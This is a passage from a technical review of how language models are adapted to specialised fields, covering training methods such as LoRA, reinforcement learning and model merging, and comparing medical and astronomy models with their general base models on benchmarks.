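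The result can be different when the training examples cover the material thoroughly. In *Dataset Construction for Training LLM to Learn Analog Circuit Knowledge*, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) started with 20 textbooks on analog circuits, totalling 7.26 million tokens. They used language-model agents to split the books into small topics and write questions, reasoning and answers on each. This produced 112.65 million tokens, about 15 times as much text as the books contained. Fine-tuning on this data raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a circuit-knowledge test from 68.9% to 84.6%. Continued pretraining on the raw textbooks before fine-tuning added little.

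That experiment suggests that restating a fact in many exercises can supply the repetition that a single textbook passage lacks. It does not show that continued pretraining is useless, because there was comparatively little raw text. Chen and colleagues gained a further 2.7 percentage points by adding a penalty for moving the model's predictions too far from those of the original model. The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

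They also compared starting points, and the best was an "instruct" model, which its developer had already trained to follow instructions. It did better than a base model or one trained for long reasoning. Companies train instruct models on millions of examples, which a university group would struggle to reproduce.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

In some fields a program can tell whether an answer is right without anyone having written out the ideal response. The developer can then let the model attempt each question several times and reward the successes. A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares the attempts with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its score is

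Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the rewards.

Suppose a model has to calculate a dose of 2 mg per kilogram for a 70-kilogram patient, and its four attempts are 140, 160, 140 and 700 mg. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct attempts a score of +1 and the wrong ones −1. Training then makes the tokens of the correct attempts more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely.

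If all four attempts are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing from the question. Reinforcement learning can therefore make a model more reliable at things it sometimes gets right, but it is a poor way to teach it a fact it never produces. It also suits arithmetic and programming much better than tasks like legal advice, where no program can determine whether an argument is sound.

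Specialised training can have severe side effects, as it did in Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a mathematics model trained with GRPO. Harmon and colleagues compared it with the Qwen2.5-Math model it came from. It newly answered 15.1% of the mathematics questions correctly but got 13.1% wrong that the earlier model had answered correctly. Across all subjects, it gained only 6.7% of the questions and lost 21.4%. Many of the losses occurred because the model ignored the instructions, and some outputs were random text in several languages. Reinforcement learning does not always cause such heavy losses. QwQ-32B, a general reasoning model in the same study, gained 10.3% of the questions and lost 5.4%.

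### Training only some of the weights

Another way to protect general knowledge is to leave the original weights alone. An adapter is a small set of new weights that developers add to a model and train while they keep the rest fixed. The best-known kind is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model stores most of its weights in large matrices (rectangular grids of numbers), and LoRA replaces a matrix W with

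W + BA,

where B and A are two much thinner matrices.

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so the developer trains 131,072 weights, about 0.8% as many as W contains. The product BA has the same shape as W, so it can alter any entry, but the changes can combine at most 16 independent patterns. A higher rank allows more complicated changes but requires training more weights.

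Training an adapter instead of the whole model mainly saves memory, because training stores several extra numbers for every weight it adjusts. The computer still has to run the whole model, so training does not become a hundred times faster. An organisation can also keep one general model and switch between adapters for different departments. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, though the model may still lose some earlier knowledge or skills while the adapter is attached.

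Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *ADEPT*, tried to find the parts of a model that can change with the least harm. They switched off one layer at a time and measured how much the loss on general text rose. The early layers usually mattered most. They then copied the layers that mattered least, and set the copies' output weights to zero so that the enlarged model initially behaved exactly like the original. Only the copies were open to training. Within them, parts that mattered more to general ability learned more slowly, according to the rule

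learning rate = 2 × (1 − importance) × base rate.

ADEPT beat full-parameter training by up to 5.76% on general tests and 5.58% on tests in the target field. It trained 15% of the parameters and took less than half the time. Those are the best cases. The results for Llama 3 8B, trained on medical text in several languages, show more of the trade-off:

| Training method | General knowledge (MMLU) | English medical exam (MedQA) | Chinese medical exam (CMB) |
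|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.3% | 58.9% | 35.6% |
| All weights | 59.2% | 59.2% | 61.7% |
| All weights, with replay | 60.0% | 59.1% | 61.7% |
| LoRA | 64.3% | 58.8% | 48.2% |
| ADEPT | 65.2% | 61.2% | 61.8% |

With LoRA, the model forgot much less than with full training but also learned much less. ADEPT matched full training on the Chinese exam while keeping nearly all of the model's general knowledge. Replay recovered less than one point of general knowledge, far less than in the German experiments, so its benefit must depend heavily on the mix and the text replayed. Scores on the English exam hardly changed except with ADEPT, which suggests that much of the large gain on the Chinese exam came about because the model started out weak in Chinese medicine.

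Full training did not always help, even in the target field. After it, Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest model in the study, scored about three points lower on general knowledge and slightly lower on two of the three medical exams. A recent small model may already have learned most of what it could get from a public medical corpus.

### Merging the adapted model with its base

A developer who finds that a specialised model has forgotten too much can try blending its weights with those of the base model. This requires no further training and no data. The simplest blend is a straight average. Spherical linear interpolation, often called SLERP, instead follows an arc between the two sets of weights:

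θ(t) = [sin((1 − t)Ω) ÷ sin Ω] θ₀ + [sin(tΩ) ÷ sin Ω] θ₁

Here θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights of the base model and the adapted model, each treated as a vector with one entry per weight. Ω is the angle between the vectors, and t sets how far to move from the base model (t = 0) towards the adapted one (t = 1).

SLERP follows an arc to avoid shrinking the weights. The straight average of two equally long vectors at right angles is only 71% as long as either, while the SLERP midpoint keeps the full length. When the angle is 10 degrees, the straight average is less than half a percent shorter, so the two methods give almost the same result. The choice matters mainly when training has moved the weights a long way.

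Neither method reliably undoes forgetting. Harmon and colleagues merged three specialised or reasoning models with the models they came from. Adding even a small share of the base model made Qwen2.5-Coder worse. A second merged model repeated words and phrases and often never reached an answer, while the third improved slightly. The researchers suspect that the weights had drifted too far apart, and note that successful merges in earlier work often combined eight or more models. Thede and colleagues also tried straight averages. The merged models that learned the new text well forgot much more than models trained with the team's adjustable replay.

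Merging has worked better for restoring conversational skill. *AstroMLab 3* could not match the amount of fine-tuning that Meta had given its instruct version of Llama, so it merged its astronomy model with Meta's. The merged model was noticeably better at conversation. An unmerged control scored almost the same on astronomy questions when it could answer in a fixed format, so the merge seems to have added general question-answering skill and little astronomy. *AstroMLab 4* blended 85% astronomy model with 15% Meta's instruct model. Both projects used DARE-TIES, which discards some of the changes that training made to each model and resolves conflicts among the rest before combining them.

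### What each method needs

The methods need very different amounts of compute, mostly because they use different amounts of text. Fine-tuning in *AstroMLab 2* took about 12 GPU-hours for a model with 8 billion parameters and 100 for one with 70 billion. Continued pretraining of the 70-billion-parameter model in *AstroMLab 4* took well over a thousand times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning a model of that size. All the methods in the table require access to the weights, although some companies will fine-tune a closed model for a customer. An organisation without that access can still change the prompt or add retrieval.

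| Method | Access to weights | Data | Compute | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | All weights | Large amounts of the field's running text, plus general text for replay | Highest, often thousands of GPU-hours or more | All weights; can add facts and vocabulary, with a high risk of forgetting |
| Supervised fine-tuning | All weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service | Questions with good answers | Often low; grows with the number of examples | Mainly behaviour and format; also facts, if many exercises restate them |
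| Reinforcement learning | All weights, or a provider's service | Questions whose answers a program or person can score | Moderate to high, because the model writes several answers to each question | How often the model produces answers it can already sometimes reach |
| LoRA adapter | The original weights, which stay fixed | Same as for the training it replaces | Much less memory than full training | A small set of added weights; tends to learn less and forget less |
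| Added layers (ADEPT) | All weights and the model's structure | The field's text, plus general text for testing the layers | Less than half the time of full training in the published tests | Copies of the layers that matter least to general ability |
| Merging | All weights of two or more related models | None, apart from test questions | Very low | A blend of existing weights; can restore conversation but is unreliable against forgetting |

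## Do specialised medical models beat the general models they came from?

Models trained further on public medical text usually do about as well as their base models on English exam questions, and only sometimes better. Larger gains occur, for example in German and in one recent model trained by reinforcement learning. But many published claims of improvement are hard to interpret because the specialised and general models differed in more than their medical training.

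### Two opposite results from 2023

*Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (Lehman et al., 2023) considers a hospital that wants software to answer questions about a patient's history from hundreds of past notes. The hospital could adopt a small model pretrained on clinical notes, fine-tune a public model trained mostly on other text, or prompt a very large general model. Small clinical models fine-tuned for the task beat larger general models given only prompts.

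Nori and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, came to the opposite conclusion. With better prompting alone, the general model GPT-4 outperformed Google's specialised Med-PaLM 2 on medical exam questions. According to *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI*, their prompting method, Medprompt, combines three techniques: choosing worked examples to suit each question, having the model write out its reasoning, and pooling its answers after asking the question several times with the answer options shuffled. Nori and colleagues suggest that medical pretraining helped earlier models because those models were small and computing power was limited.

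Neither result isolates the effect of medical training. The small clinical models had been trained on the task itself, unlike the large general models. GPT-4 and Med-PaLM 2 came from different companies, so GPT-4's lead cannot show whether medical training improved Med-PaLM 2's base model.

The same problem affects newer work. In *Mapping Clinical Intent in Internet Hospitals*, a Chinese model with only 0.1 billion parameters was trained on a hospital's own data to sort patients' requests. It outperformed the general Qwen2.5-7B and the medical HuatuoGPT-II, neither of which had been trained on those data. The paper acknowledges that the comparison was unequal. HuatuoGPT-II contained far more knowledge about drugs, but the task depended on the hospital's administrative rules, such as which words mark a request for a repeat prescription. The result is good evidence that training on the task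 helps, but it doesn't show that medical training does.

### Rules for a fair comparison

Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2025), in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, designed a comparison to isolate medical training. Their approach amounts to four rules, which would work equally well for law or chemistry:

1. Compare the specialised model with its own base model. Otherwise a difference in size, design or age could explain the result.
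2. Choose the best prompt for each model separately.
3. Check whether chance could explain the difference.
4. Leave out any test whose questions were part of the specialised training.

One study looked at nine publications that introduced medical models. Six compared the model with the general model it came from, two made some allowance for the choice of prompt, and none tested whether the difference could be due to chance.

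Trivial details of a prompt can change a model's score. On one set of clinical questions, Clinical-Camel-70B did best when double asterisks surrounded the word "Question" and an equals sign followed it. Its base model, Llama-2-70B, did best with three hash marks before the word and a colon after it. Jeong and colleagues therefore tried up to 110 combinations of format and worked examples for each model, and kept the one that scored highest on a separate set of questions.

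To check for chance, they used a bootstrap test. The difference between two models on a test is

difference = (questions only the medical model got right − questions only the base model got right) ÷ all questions.

Suppose a test has 135 questions, as one anatomy test in the study did. If the medical model correctly answers 12 questions that the base model misses, and the base model correctly answers 8 that the medical model misses, the medical model leads by 4 ÷ 135, or about 3 percentage points. The bootstrap draws 135 questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference. It does this 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the results form an interval, which in this example would run from roughly −4 to +9 points. Because the interval includes zero, the researchers would call the result a tie.

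### Ten medical models against their base models

Jeong and colleagues tested ten medical language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, built on Llama 2, Llama 3 or Mistral, and two medical vision-language models, which answer questions about images such as X-rays. The table shows the share of pairings of a medical model with a test in which the medical model beat, tied with or lost to the general model it came from.

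| Questions | Condition | Won | Tied | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | No examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Medical knowledge | Three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Medical knowledge | After fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes | No examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes | Three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Clinical notes | After fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |
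| Medical images | No examples | 6.3% | 75.0% | 18.8% |
| Medical images | Three examples | 6.3% | 81.3% | 12.5% |
| Medical images | After fine-tuning | 16.7% | 66.7% | 16.7% |

The 56.7% loss rate on clinical notes comes from just 30 pairings, with 8 wins, 5 ties and 17 losses. Only three of the eight note tests were usable in this condition, because the notes in the others were too long to leave room for examples.

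Some of the losses also reflected the form of the answer more than medical knowledge. BioMedGPT-LM-7B lost to its base model on all eight note tests when it answered freely without examples, often because it refused to answer or wrote something irrelevant. When the researchers restricted the output to the answer letters, it won four of the eight. The same restriction cut the medical models' overall loss rate on knowledge questions without examples from 34.8% to 14.6%, but their win rate was still only 16.9%. Medical training therefore seems to have made some models worse at following the format while adding little knowledge that was detectable in these tests.

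A few models improved. With three examples in the prompt, BioMistral-7B beat its base model on six of 13 knowledge tests and did worse on none, although its scores were fairly low. Med42-v1-70B beat its own base model on two of the three tests using clinical notes and tied on the third.

The medical models had their most consistent advantage after fine-tuning, in which the researchers trained each medical model and its base model on practice questions for the same test. The medical models won more than half of the comparisons on medical knowledge and lost none, but their average gain was only 1.6 percentage points. Models built on Llama 3 tended to win less often than those built on the older Llama 2. Nearly all the medical models had been trained on papers from PubMed, the biomedical literature database, and Jeong and colleagues point out that general training data often includes PubMed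 already.

The study used only questions with fixed answers, so it doesn't show whether medical training improves free-text advice. The researchers mostly fine-tuned with LoRA adapters, and training all the weights might have given different results.

### How a poor comparison creates a win

Jeong and colleagues then repeated the comparison on the same models and questions without their own rules, to see how much the rules mattered. They chose the prompt that suited the medical model, gave the base model the same prompt, and counted any lead as a win. On knowledge questions, with no examples in the prompt, the medical models' win rate rose from 9.0% to 74.2%.

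Using a shared prompt inflates the result because searching for a prompt can raise a model's score, and only one of the two models benefits from the search. For Clinical-Camel-70B, sharing the prompt was enough to raise the win rate on knowledge questions with three examples from zero to 54.5% and eliminate all its losses. Ignoring chance also inflates the result. Two equally good models rarely get exactly the same score, so a medical model with no real advantage will still "win" about half the time if chance favours neither model.

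A mismatched baseline can distort the comparison in either direction. In one earlier paper, the medical model Meditron-70B was fine-tuned on a set of exam questions and compared with a model that wasn't, which favoured Meditron. The general model Llama-3-8B, meanwhile, outscored older medical models on a public leaderboard, including one with 70 billion parameters. That result shows how quickly general models improved, but it doesn't show that medical training had failed.

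### Why a model can sound expert before it knows more

Gains from further training on English medical papers are hard to find, because general models were probably already trained on many of them. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap…*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) instead filtered 7.3 million medical documents from a large collection of German web pages, continued pretraining three models on them, and merged each result with the original model.

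After adaptation, average accuracy on four German medical tests rose from 59.1% to 65.3% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 49.7% to 56.5% for Mistral-7B. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, improved less, from 71.9% to 74.9%. Each Mistral-Small score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so its gain could be partly chance. The adapted models also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages.

The team's follow-up, *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues, 2026), examined how such gains develop during training. The researchers adapted eight Qwen models, with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, to German medicine and saved 18 versions of each along the way. They merged every version with the original model and measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests. To measure preference, they had GPT-5-mini compare written answers from each version and the original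 model and pick the better one.

To compare the pace of the two, they fitted a curve that rises quickly and then levels off:

share of the total gain reached = 1 − e^(−x/τ)

Here x is the number of training tokens so far, and τ determines how quickly the curve rises. The curve reaches 90% when x is about 2.3 times τ. Preference reached that point after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, and multiple-choice accuracy after 3.5 billion.

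The evidence for this difference is suggestive. Only six of the eight models had knowledge curves clear enough to use, and preference levelled off first in five of those six. If preference and knowledge really improved at the same pace, a result at least this lopsided would occur about 6% of the time (p = 0.06), which is above the usual 5% cut-off.

Other measurements also suggest that the models picked up the vocabulary of German medicine before they had finished learning its facts. GPT-5-mini also scored the answers on separate qualities, and its scores for helpfulness, clarity and engagement levelled off early while factuality kept rising. A check that used no AI judge compared how often each version used particular words and word pieces, and found that these frequencies changed mostly in the first 2 billion tokens.

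A model probably learns clinical style before medical facts because the style is repeated more often in its training data. Thousands of documents show how German clinicians word a finding, but perhaps only a few mention a particular drug interaction. Readers could easily mistake the change in style for expertise, so a developer who judged progress only by readers' preferences might stop training when the model sounds like a doctor but still lacks much of the knowledge it could have gained.

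Doll and colleagues also tested whether an adapted model could replace the next larger general model in its family. Adaptation raised Qwen2.5-7B's preference score against the general 14-billion-parameter version from 0.26 to 0.46, close to the 0.5 that would mean equality. The 3-billion-parameter version remained far behind the 7-billion-parameter one, with its score rising from 0.07 to 0.16. In multiple-choice accuracy, the adapted Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters reached at least 92.5% of the next larger model's score, compared with about 85% for the two smallest Qwen3 models. The larger models had no extra training on German medical text, so these comparisons are more useful for choosing a model for a clinic than for measuring the benefit of adaptation alone.

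For a clinic with limited hardware, this can be a good trade. Adapting Qwen2.5-7B took about 250 GPU-hours, or roughly $500 at $2 an hour. But only two of the eight adapted models scored higher than their originals on a German version of HealthBench, a set of health conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. Qwen3-8B scored below its original on this test and slightly below it on preference. The HealthBench sample had only 180 conversations, most of them machine-translated, so small changes in these scores mean little.

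### Reading medical papers and patient records

Medical work also requires evaluating evidence, which is a different skill from recalling facts. *CareMedEval dataset* (Bonzi, Guiggi and colleagues, 2025) tests this skill with 534 questions about 37 scientific articles. The questions come from official and practice exams for French medical students. A typical question asks for the main limitation of a clinical trial. Several options can be correct, and the strictest score counts only answers that select exactly the right set.

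With the full article in the prompt, Google's MedGemma-27B got 28% of the questions exactly right and its general counterpart, Gemma 3, got 27%. II-Medical-8B got 13%, while its base model, Qwen3-8B, got 19%. The difference was statistically significant for II-Medical-8B but not for MedGemma under McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong.

Bonzi and colleagues gave every model the same prompt, so II-Medical may have scored lower partly because the prompt suited it badly. The test also includes the article, so recalling medical facts helps less. Reasoning affected scores more than specialisation did. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 19% to 35% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

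Medical models have not shown a consistent lead on patient records either. *MedLoCoMo* (2026) tested models on questions about long medical histories, including questions that required information from several hospital admissions. MedGemma-27B had the highest overall score among the specialised models, largely because it was good at declining questions that had no answer, but it was weak at combining facts from different admissions. *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support* found that general models tended to do better than medical ones on emergency-department tasks, especially at answering questions. Both studies compared medical models with a range of general ones, so they are more useful for choosing a model than for measuring what medical training adds.

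### A large gain from reinforcement learning

The strongest recent result in favour of specialisation comes from Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *HuatuoGPT-3*. They trained two open medical models by reinforcement learning, without a separate supervised fine-tuning stage. They added answers from a "teacher" model to supply facts that the models would never produce by themselves.

For each training question, the model writes eight answers of its own. The teacher's answer joins them only if it earns a higher reward:

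reward(teacher) > highest reward among the model's own answers.

The method also strengthens learning from words that the model would rarely have chosen itself. Training drops each of the teacher's answers once the model can do better. In a small trial with an invented drug called AHA-Medicine, the model learned about the drug with the new method but not with ordinary reinforcement learning, because it never came up with the name on its own.

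The larger model, HuatuoGPT-3-27B, started from Alibaba's general Qwen3.8-27B. The table compares these two models and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The HealthBench tests score written answers against physicians' criteria, while Medbullets and MedXpertQA are multiple-choice.

| Model | HealthBench Professional | HealthBench | Medbullets | MedXpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B (base model) | 33.3 | 55.5 | 80.5 | 40.8 |
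| HuatuoGPT-3-27B | 71.4 | 70.1 | 87.3 | 48.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5 | 57.8 | 88.9 | 64.4 |

The specialised 27-billion-parameter model gained 38 points on HealthBench Professional, which is much too large a gain to be luck and put it ahead of a frontier model. Its gains on multiple-choice questions were only about 7 points each, and it remained 16 points behind GPT-6 Astra on MedXpertQA.

The training probably explains much of this pattern. To train the model on written answers, Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 to create medical questions from published case reports, each with a list of points that the answer should cover. The reward depended on how many of these points the model covered, so the training questions differed from HealthBench's but were scored by the same method. In a smaller experiment, rewarding only multiple-choice answers mainly improved multiple-choice scores, and rewarding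 only written answers mainly improved HealthBench scores.

The gain still matters, because covering the points a physician would want is a large part of a good answer. HealthBench Professional also adjusts its scores for length, so the model could not score higher just by writing more. But the result is stronger evidence of learning to write more complete answers than of learning much more medicine. A test with a different marking method, or a blind comparison by physicians, would show how far the improvement extends.

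In the same study, the size of the gain depends on the baseline, even within one model family. In their controlled experiments, Chen and colleagues started with Qwen3-8B-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and raised its HealthBench score from 22.1 to 67.2. Alibaba's finished general version, Qwen3-8B, scored 45.9. The gain is therefore 45 points over the starting model but 21 over the general model that a user would otherwise choose.

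### Why the results differ

Language explains some of the disagreement. The German models gained more than most of the English ones, just as Llama gained more on the Chinese medical exam than on the English one in the ADEPT experiments. A general model may have been trained on plenty of medical text in English but much less in German. The language of the specialist text matters too. BioMistral-7B, which was trained mainly on English papers, averaged 43.6% on the German tests in the earlier study by Doll and colleagues, while a newer version of the general Mistral-7B scored 49.7% without added medical training.

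The age of the base model probably matters too. In *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026), MedGemma-4B and BioMed-R1-8B scored about 17% and 20% higher than their base models, in relative terms, but the general Qwen3-8B had the best average score in the comparison. So an older model may improve with adaptation and still score lower than a newer general one. The German experiments fit this explanation, since the Qwen3 models generally improved less than the older Qwen2.5 models.

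HuatuoGPT-3, however, improved greatly on the recent base model it started from. Its training rewarded better answers instead of supplying more public text. Recent general models may gain little from training on the medical literature again, but still gain a lot from training on what physicians want in an answer.

Size has a less consistent effect. Mistral-Small gained less from German text than the two smaller models in the same study, as expected if larger models already know more. But among the eight Qwen models, one of the smallest and one of the largest made the clearest gains in knowledge. Lower running costs are a stronger practical reason to use small specialised models. *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* reports that the MedGemma models beat much larger general models on tasks with medical images and lost only a little general ability. The most expensive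 general model in its comparison cost 500 times as much to run as MedGemma-4B.

Training on private patient records may improve a general model more than training on public papers, because general models were not trained on those records. Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations*, pretrained models on 80 billion tokens of patient records from NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, and 627 billion tokens of internet text. The records made up about 11% of the text, a far larger share than medical papers are likely to have in a general training set. The researchers built the models for decisions that affect patient flow, cost and quality of care. These decisions depend on how a particular hospital works, and medical exams do not test them.

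## What has specialisation achieved in astronomy, chemistry and other natural sciences?

Astronomy has the clearest record, because overlapping groups of researchers have adapted Meta's Llama models to it several times since 2023 and tested most of the adapted models on the same questions. The first ones recalled less astronomy than the general models they were built from. Later ones matched the best general models at recalling astronomical facts but were far worse at solving problems.

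### The first astronomy models fell behind

The first AstroLLaMA was LLaMA-2-7B with a LoRA adapter trained on the abstracts of 326,238 astronomy papers. A second version was also trained on the papers' introductions and conclusions. At first nobody could say how good either was, because there was no large astronomy benchmark.

The AstroMLab group built a multiple-choice test from 885 articles in the *Annual Review of Astronomy and Astrophysics*, a journal in which leading researchers summarise their fields. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote five questions about each article, with four answer options each, for a total of 4,425 questions. The questions are about as hard as the general exams in American astrophysics PhD programmes.

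*AstroMLab 2* used this test at two stages of training. Before any fine-tuning for conversation, the model's answer was the letter to which it assigned the highest probability. After that fine-tuning, the chat model explained its reasoning and then answered. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for models trained on abstracts, introductions and conclusions.

| Base model | Letter, original | Letter, adapted | Chat, original | Chat, adapted |
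|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 51.3 | 44.3 | 50.3 | 41.4 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 72.0 | 71.9 | 72.9 | 61.8 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 73.9 | 76.0 | 70.7 | 64.7 |

Continued pretraining on astronomy papers made the smallest model worse, left the middle one unchanged and improved the largest, which has 70 billion parameters, by 2.1 points. Fine-tuning then did more harm, and all three adapted chat models scored well below Meta's own. The largest model had therefore learned some astronomy but had become worse at answering questions about it. The fine-tuning data contained only about 30,000 example conversations, a third of them about astronomy, while Meta had trained its chat models on far more.

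Better training text helped a little. A chat version of LLaMA-3-8B trained on machine-written summaries of whole papers scored 69.0%, compared with 61.8% for one trained on the poorer text, but this was still below the original model's score.

### What AstroSage changed

*AstroMLab 3: Achieving GPT-4o Level Performance in Astronomy* (De Haan, Ting and colleagues, 2024) introduced AstroSage 8B, the first astronomy model that clearly beat its base model, in this case Llama 3.1 8B. AstroSage's training differed from AstroLLaMA's in three main ways.

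The first was the training data. The team used the full text of about 250,000 preprints, nearly 30,000 Wikipedia articles and about 800 textbooks, 3.3 billion tokens in total. They also removed the 2% of text that a language model predicted least well, much of which the PDF conversion software had garbled.

The second was the number of questions. A language model wrote more than 11 million question-and-answer pairs from the papers. A grading model then scored each pair on whether it was correct, made sense without the paper, mattered to astronomers and was good overall. The team kept the 8.8 million pairs with perfect scores, about 850 times as many as the astronomy conversations used for AstroLLaMA.

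The third was the merge with Meta's chat model described earlier, in which that model supplied a quarter of the blend.

AstroSage 8B scored 80.9% on the 4,425 questions, compared with 72.9% for its base model and 80.4% for GPT-4o. With this many questions, chance can move a score by about 1.2 points either way, so AstroSage and GPT-4o effectively tied. The gain over the base model is much too large to be due to chance. The team excluded the review articles the questions were based on from the training data. In a small blind test on 15 cosmology questions, three evaluators preferred AstroSage's answers to those of Meta's chat model of the same size 73% of the time.

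De Haan and colleagues changed the text, the questions and the merging at the same time, so their result cannot show how much each contributed. In preliminary trials reported in *AstroMLab 2*, training on the full text of the preprints alone did not improve an 8-billion-parameter model, but adding curated material from elsewhere did. The textbooks and the millions of questions restate the same facts many times, so they probably mattered more than the research papers.

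AstroSage also could not reliably recall one kind of rare fact, the first author of a paper given its identifier. Its developers had trained it on the title, date, identifier and first author of each paper in its corpus, hoping that users could refer to papers by name. Such a model needs a search tool to give accurate references.

### Did a larger model gain as much?

*AstroMLab 4* applied a similar training method to Llama 3.1 70B. The team cleaned the text further and mixed in general web text to limit forgetting. They also added worked examples of reasoning in science, mathematics and programming to the fine-tuning data, so that the model could write out its reasoning before answering.

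AstroSage 70B, a model specialised for astronomy, scored 89.0% on a set of 3,846 astronomy questions, while its base model scored 82.5%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had filtered the set to remove questions that depended on the details of one particular paper. AstroSage 70B also beat Llama 3.1 405B, a general model from the same family as the base model with almost six times as many parameters, which scored 85.8%.

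Three of the best general models of late 2025, GPT-5.2 (89.4%), Claude Opus 4.5 (89.0%) and Gemini 3 Pro (88.9%), scored almost the same as AstroSage 70B. The cheaper Gemini 3 Flash scored 90.3%. AstroSage 70B was ready in May 2025, so specialisation let an academic team reach that level of recall about half a year before these general models.

The gain was similar at 70 billion parameters (6.5 points) and 8 billion (6.2 points on the cleaned questions). The larger model should have gained less if larger general models already contained most of the useful information in the astronomy corpus.

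AstroSage 8B tied with GPT-4o on the original test but scored lower on the cleaned one, with 81.9% against 85.1%. Questions about individual papers may have helped AstroSage in the original test, although the version of GPT-4o may also have changed between the tests.

### Olympiad problems reverse the ranking

All these questions are multiple-choice. In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models*, Lama, Das and colleagues (2026) instead gave models problems to solve. Several of the researchers had helped build AstroSage, so they had no obvious reason to want it to do badly.

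The test used 300 free-response questions set between 2017 and 2026 in the US astronomy Olympiad, a competition for school students. All the models attempted the 204 questions that can be answered without looking at an image. GPT-5 compared each answer with a reference solution and gave full credit, half credit or none.

GPT-5.5 scored 70.8% of the available credit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 68.1% and AstroSage 70B scored 33.3%. The next table compares some of the Olympiad results with those from the cleaned multiple-choice test. GPT-OSS is a pair of general models whose weights OpenAI lets anyone download.

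| Model | Multiple choice | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|
| AstroSage 8B | 81.9% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B (chat version for the Olympiad) | 82.5% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 84.0% | 32.8% |
| AstroSage 70B | 89.0% | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 85.7% | 65.4% |

AstroSage 70B leads GPT-OSS 120B by 3.3 points on the multiple-choice test but earns only about half as much credit on the problems.

The apparent tie between AstroSage 70B and GPT-OSS 20B depends on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, AstroSage 70B rose slightly to 36.3%, but GPT-OSS 20B jumped to 48.8%. GPT-5.5 and GPT-OSS 120B kept their large leads with both judges.

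The Olympiad problems and solutions are public, so general models trained on much of the web may have seen some of them. Lama and colleagues could not rule this out.

### Which base model is the right comparison?

GPT-5.5's lead shows that astronomers should use it for such problems, but it shows very little about whether astronomy training works, because GPT-5.5 is much newer than Llama 3.1. As with the medical models, a fair test would compare the specialised model with the model it was trained from, or one close to it.

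Lama and colleagues compared AstroSage 70B with the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. AstroSage scored 7.4 percentage points higher, equal to full credit on 15 of the 204 Olympiad problems. This is a moderate gain, and chance could account for some of it, because each model answered each question only once. AstroSage's extra training also included worked reasoning in mathematics and science, which may have helped at least as much with these problems as the astronomy papers did.

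AstroSage 8B's reported gain of 8.3 points is misleading. It matches the difference between AstroSage's 10.0% and the 1.7% scored by a version of Llama 3.1 8B without instruction training, whose score almost any fine-tuning would have raised. The older Llama 3 8B Instruct, which Meta had trained to follow instructions, scored 12.0%, two points above AstroSage 8B.

The same comparison uses a stricter baseline for AstroLLaMA-3-8B, reporting a loss of 3.7 points against what appears to be Llama 3 8B Instruct. Against that baseline, neither small astronomy model shows a gain. The ideal baseline for AstroSage 8B would be the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, which Lama and colleagues did not test. A two-point difference equals the credit for only four problems, so the safest conclusion is that AstroSage 8B solves these problems about as well as a general chat model of its size.

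### Why recall and problem-solving give different verdicts

One of the multiple-choice questions is about the most likely initial mass of stars that become planetary nebulae, the glowing shells of gas that some dying stars throw off. The test gives the answer as 1.0 to 1.5 times the mass of the Sun. A model will recognise this answer if it appeared often enough in the training text, but algebra would not help it work the answer out. *AstroMLab 4* found that letting models reason before answering did not improve most of their scores, as one would expect from a test of recall.

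One of the Olympiad problems asks about an imaginary atom in which gravity, and no electric force, holds an electron in orbit around a neutron. The electron's angular momentum is ħ, the reduced Planck constant, and the task is to find the radius of the orbit. If the electron has mass m and speed v, the neutron has mass M and the radius is r, the two conditions are

mvr = ħ and GMm ÷ r² = mv² ÷ r,

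where G is the gravitational constant. The first equation gives v = ħ ÷ (mr). Substituting this into the second gives

r = ħ² ÷ (GMm²) ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ metres,

which is more than a hundred times the diameter of the observable universe. Every fact needed here is in an introductory physics textbook. A model fails by choosing the wrong equation, slipping in the algebra or mishandling an exponent, and reading another 100,000 astronomy papers would do little to prevent that.

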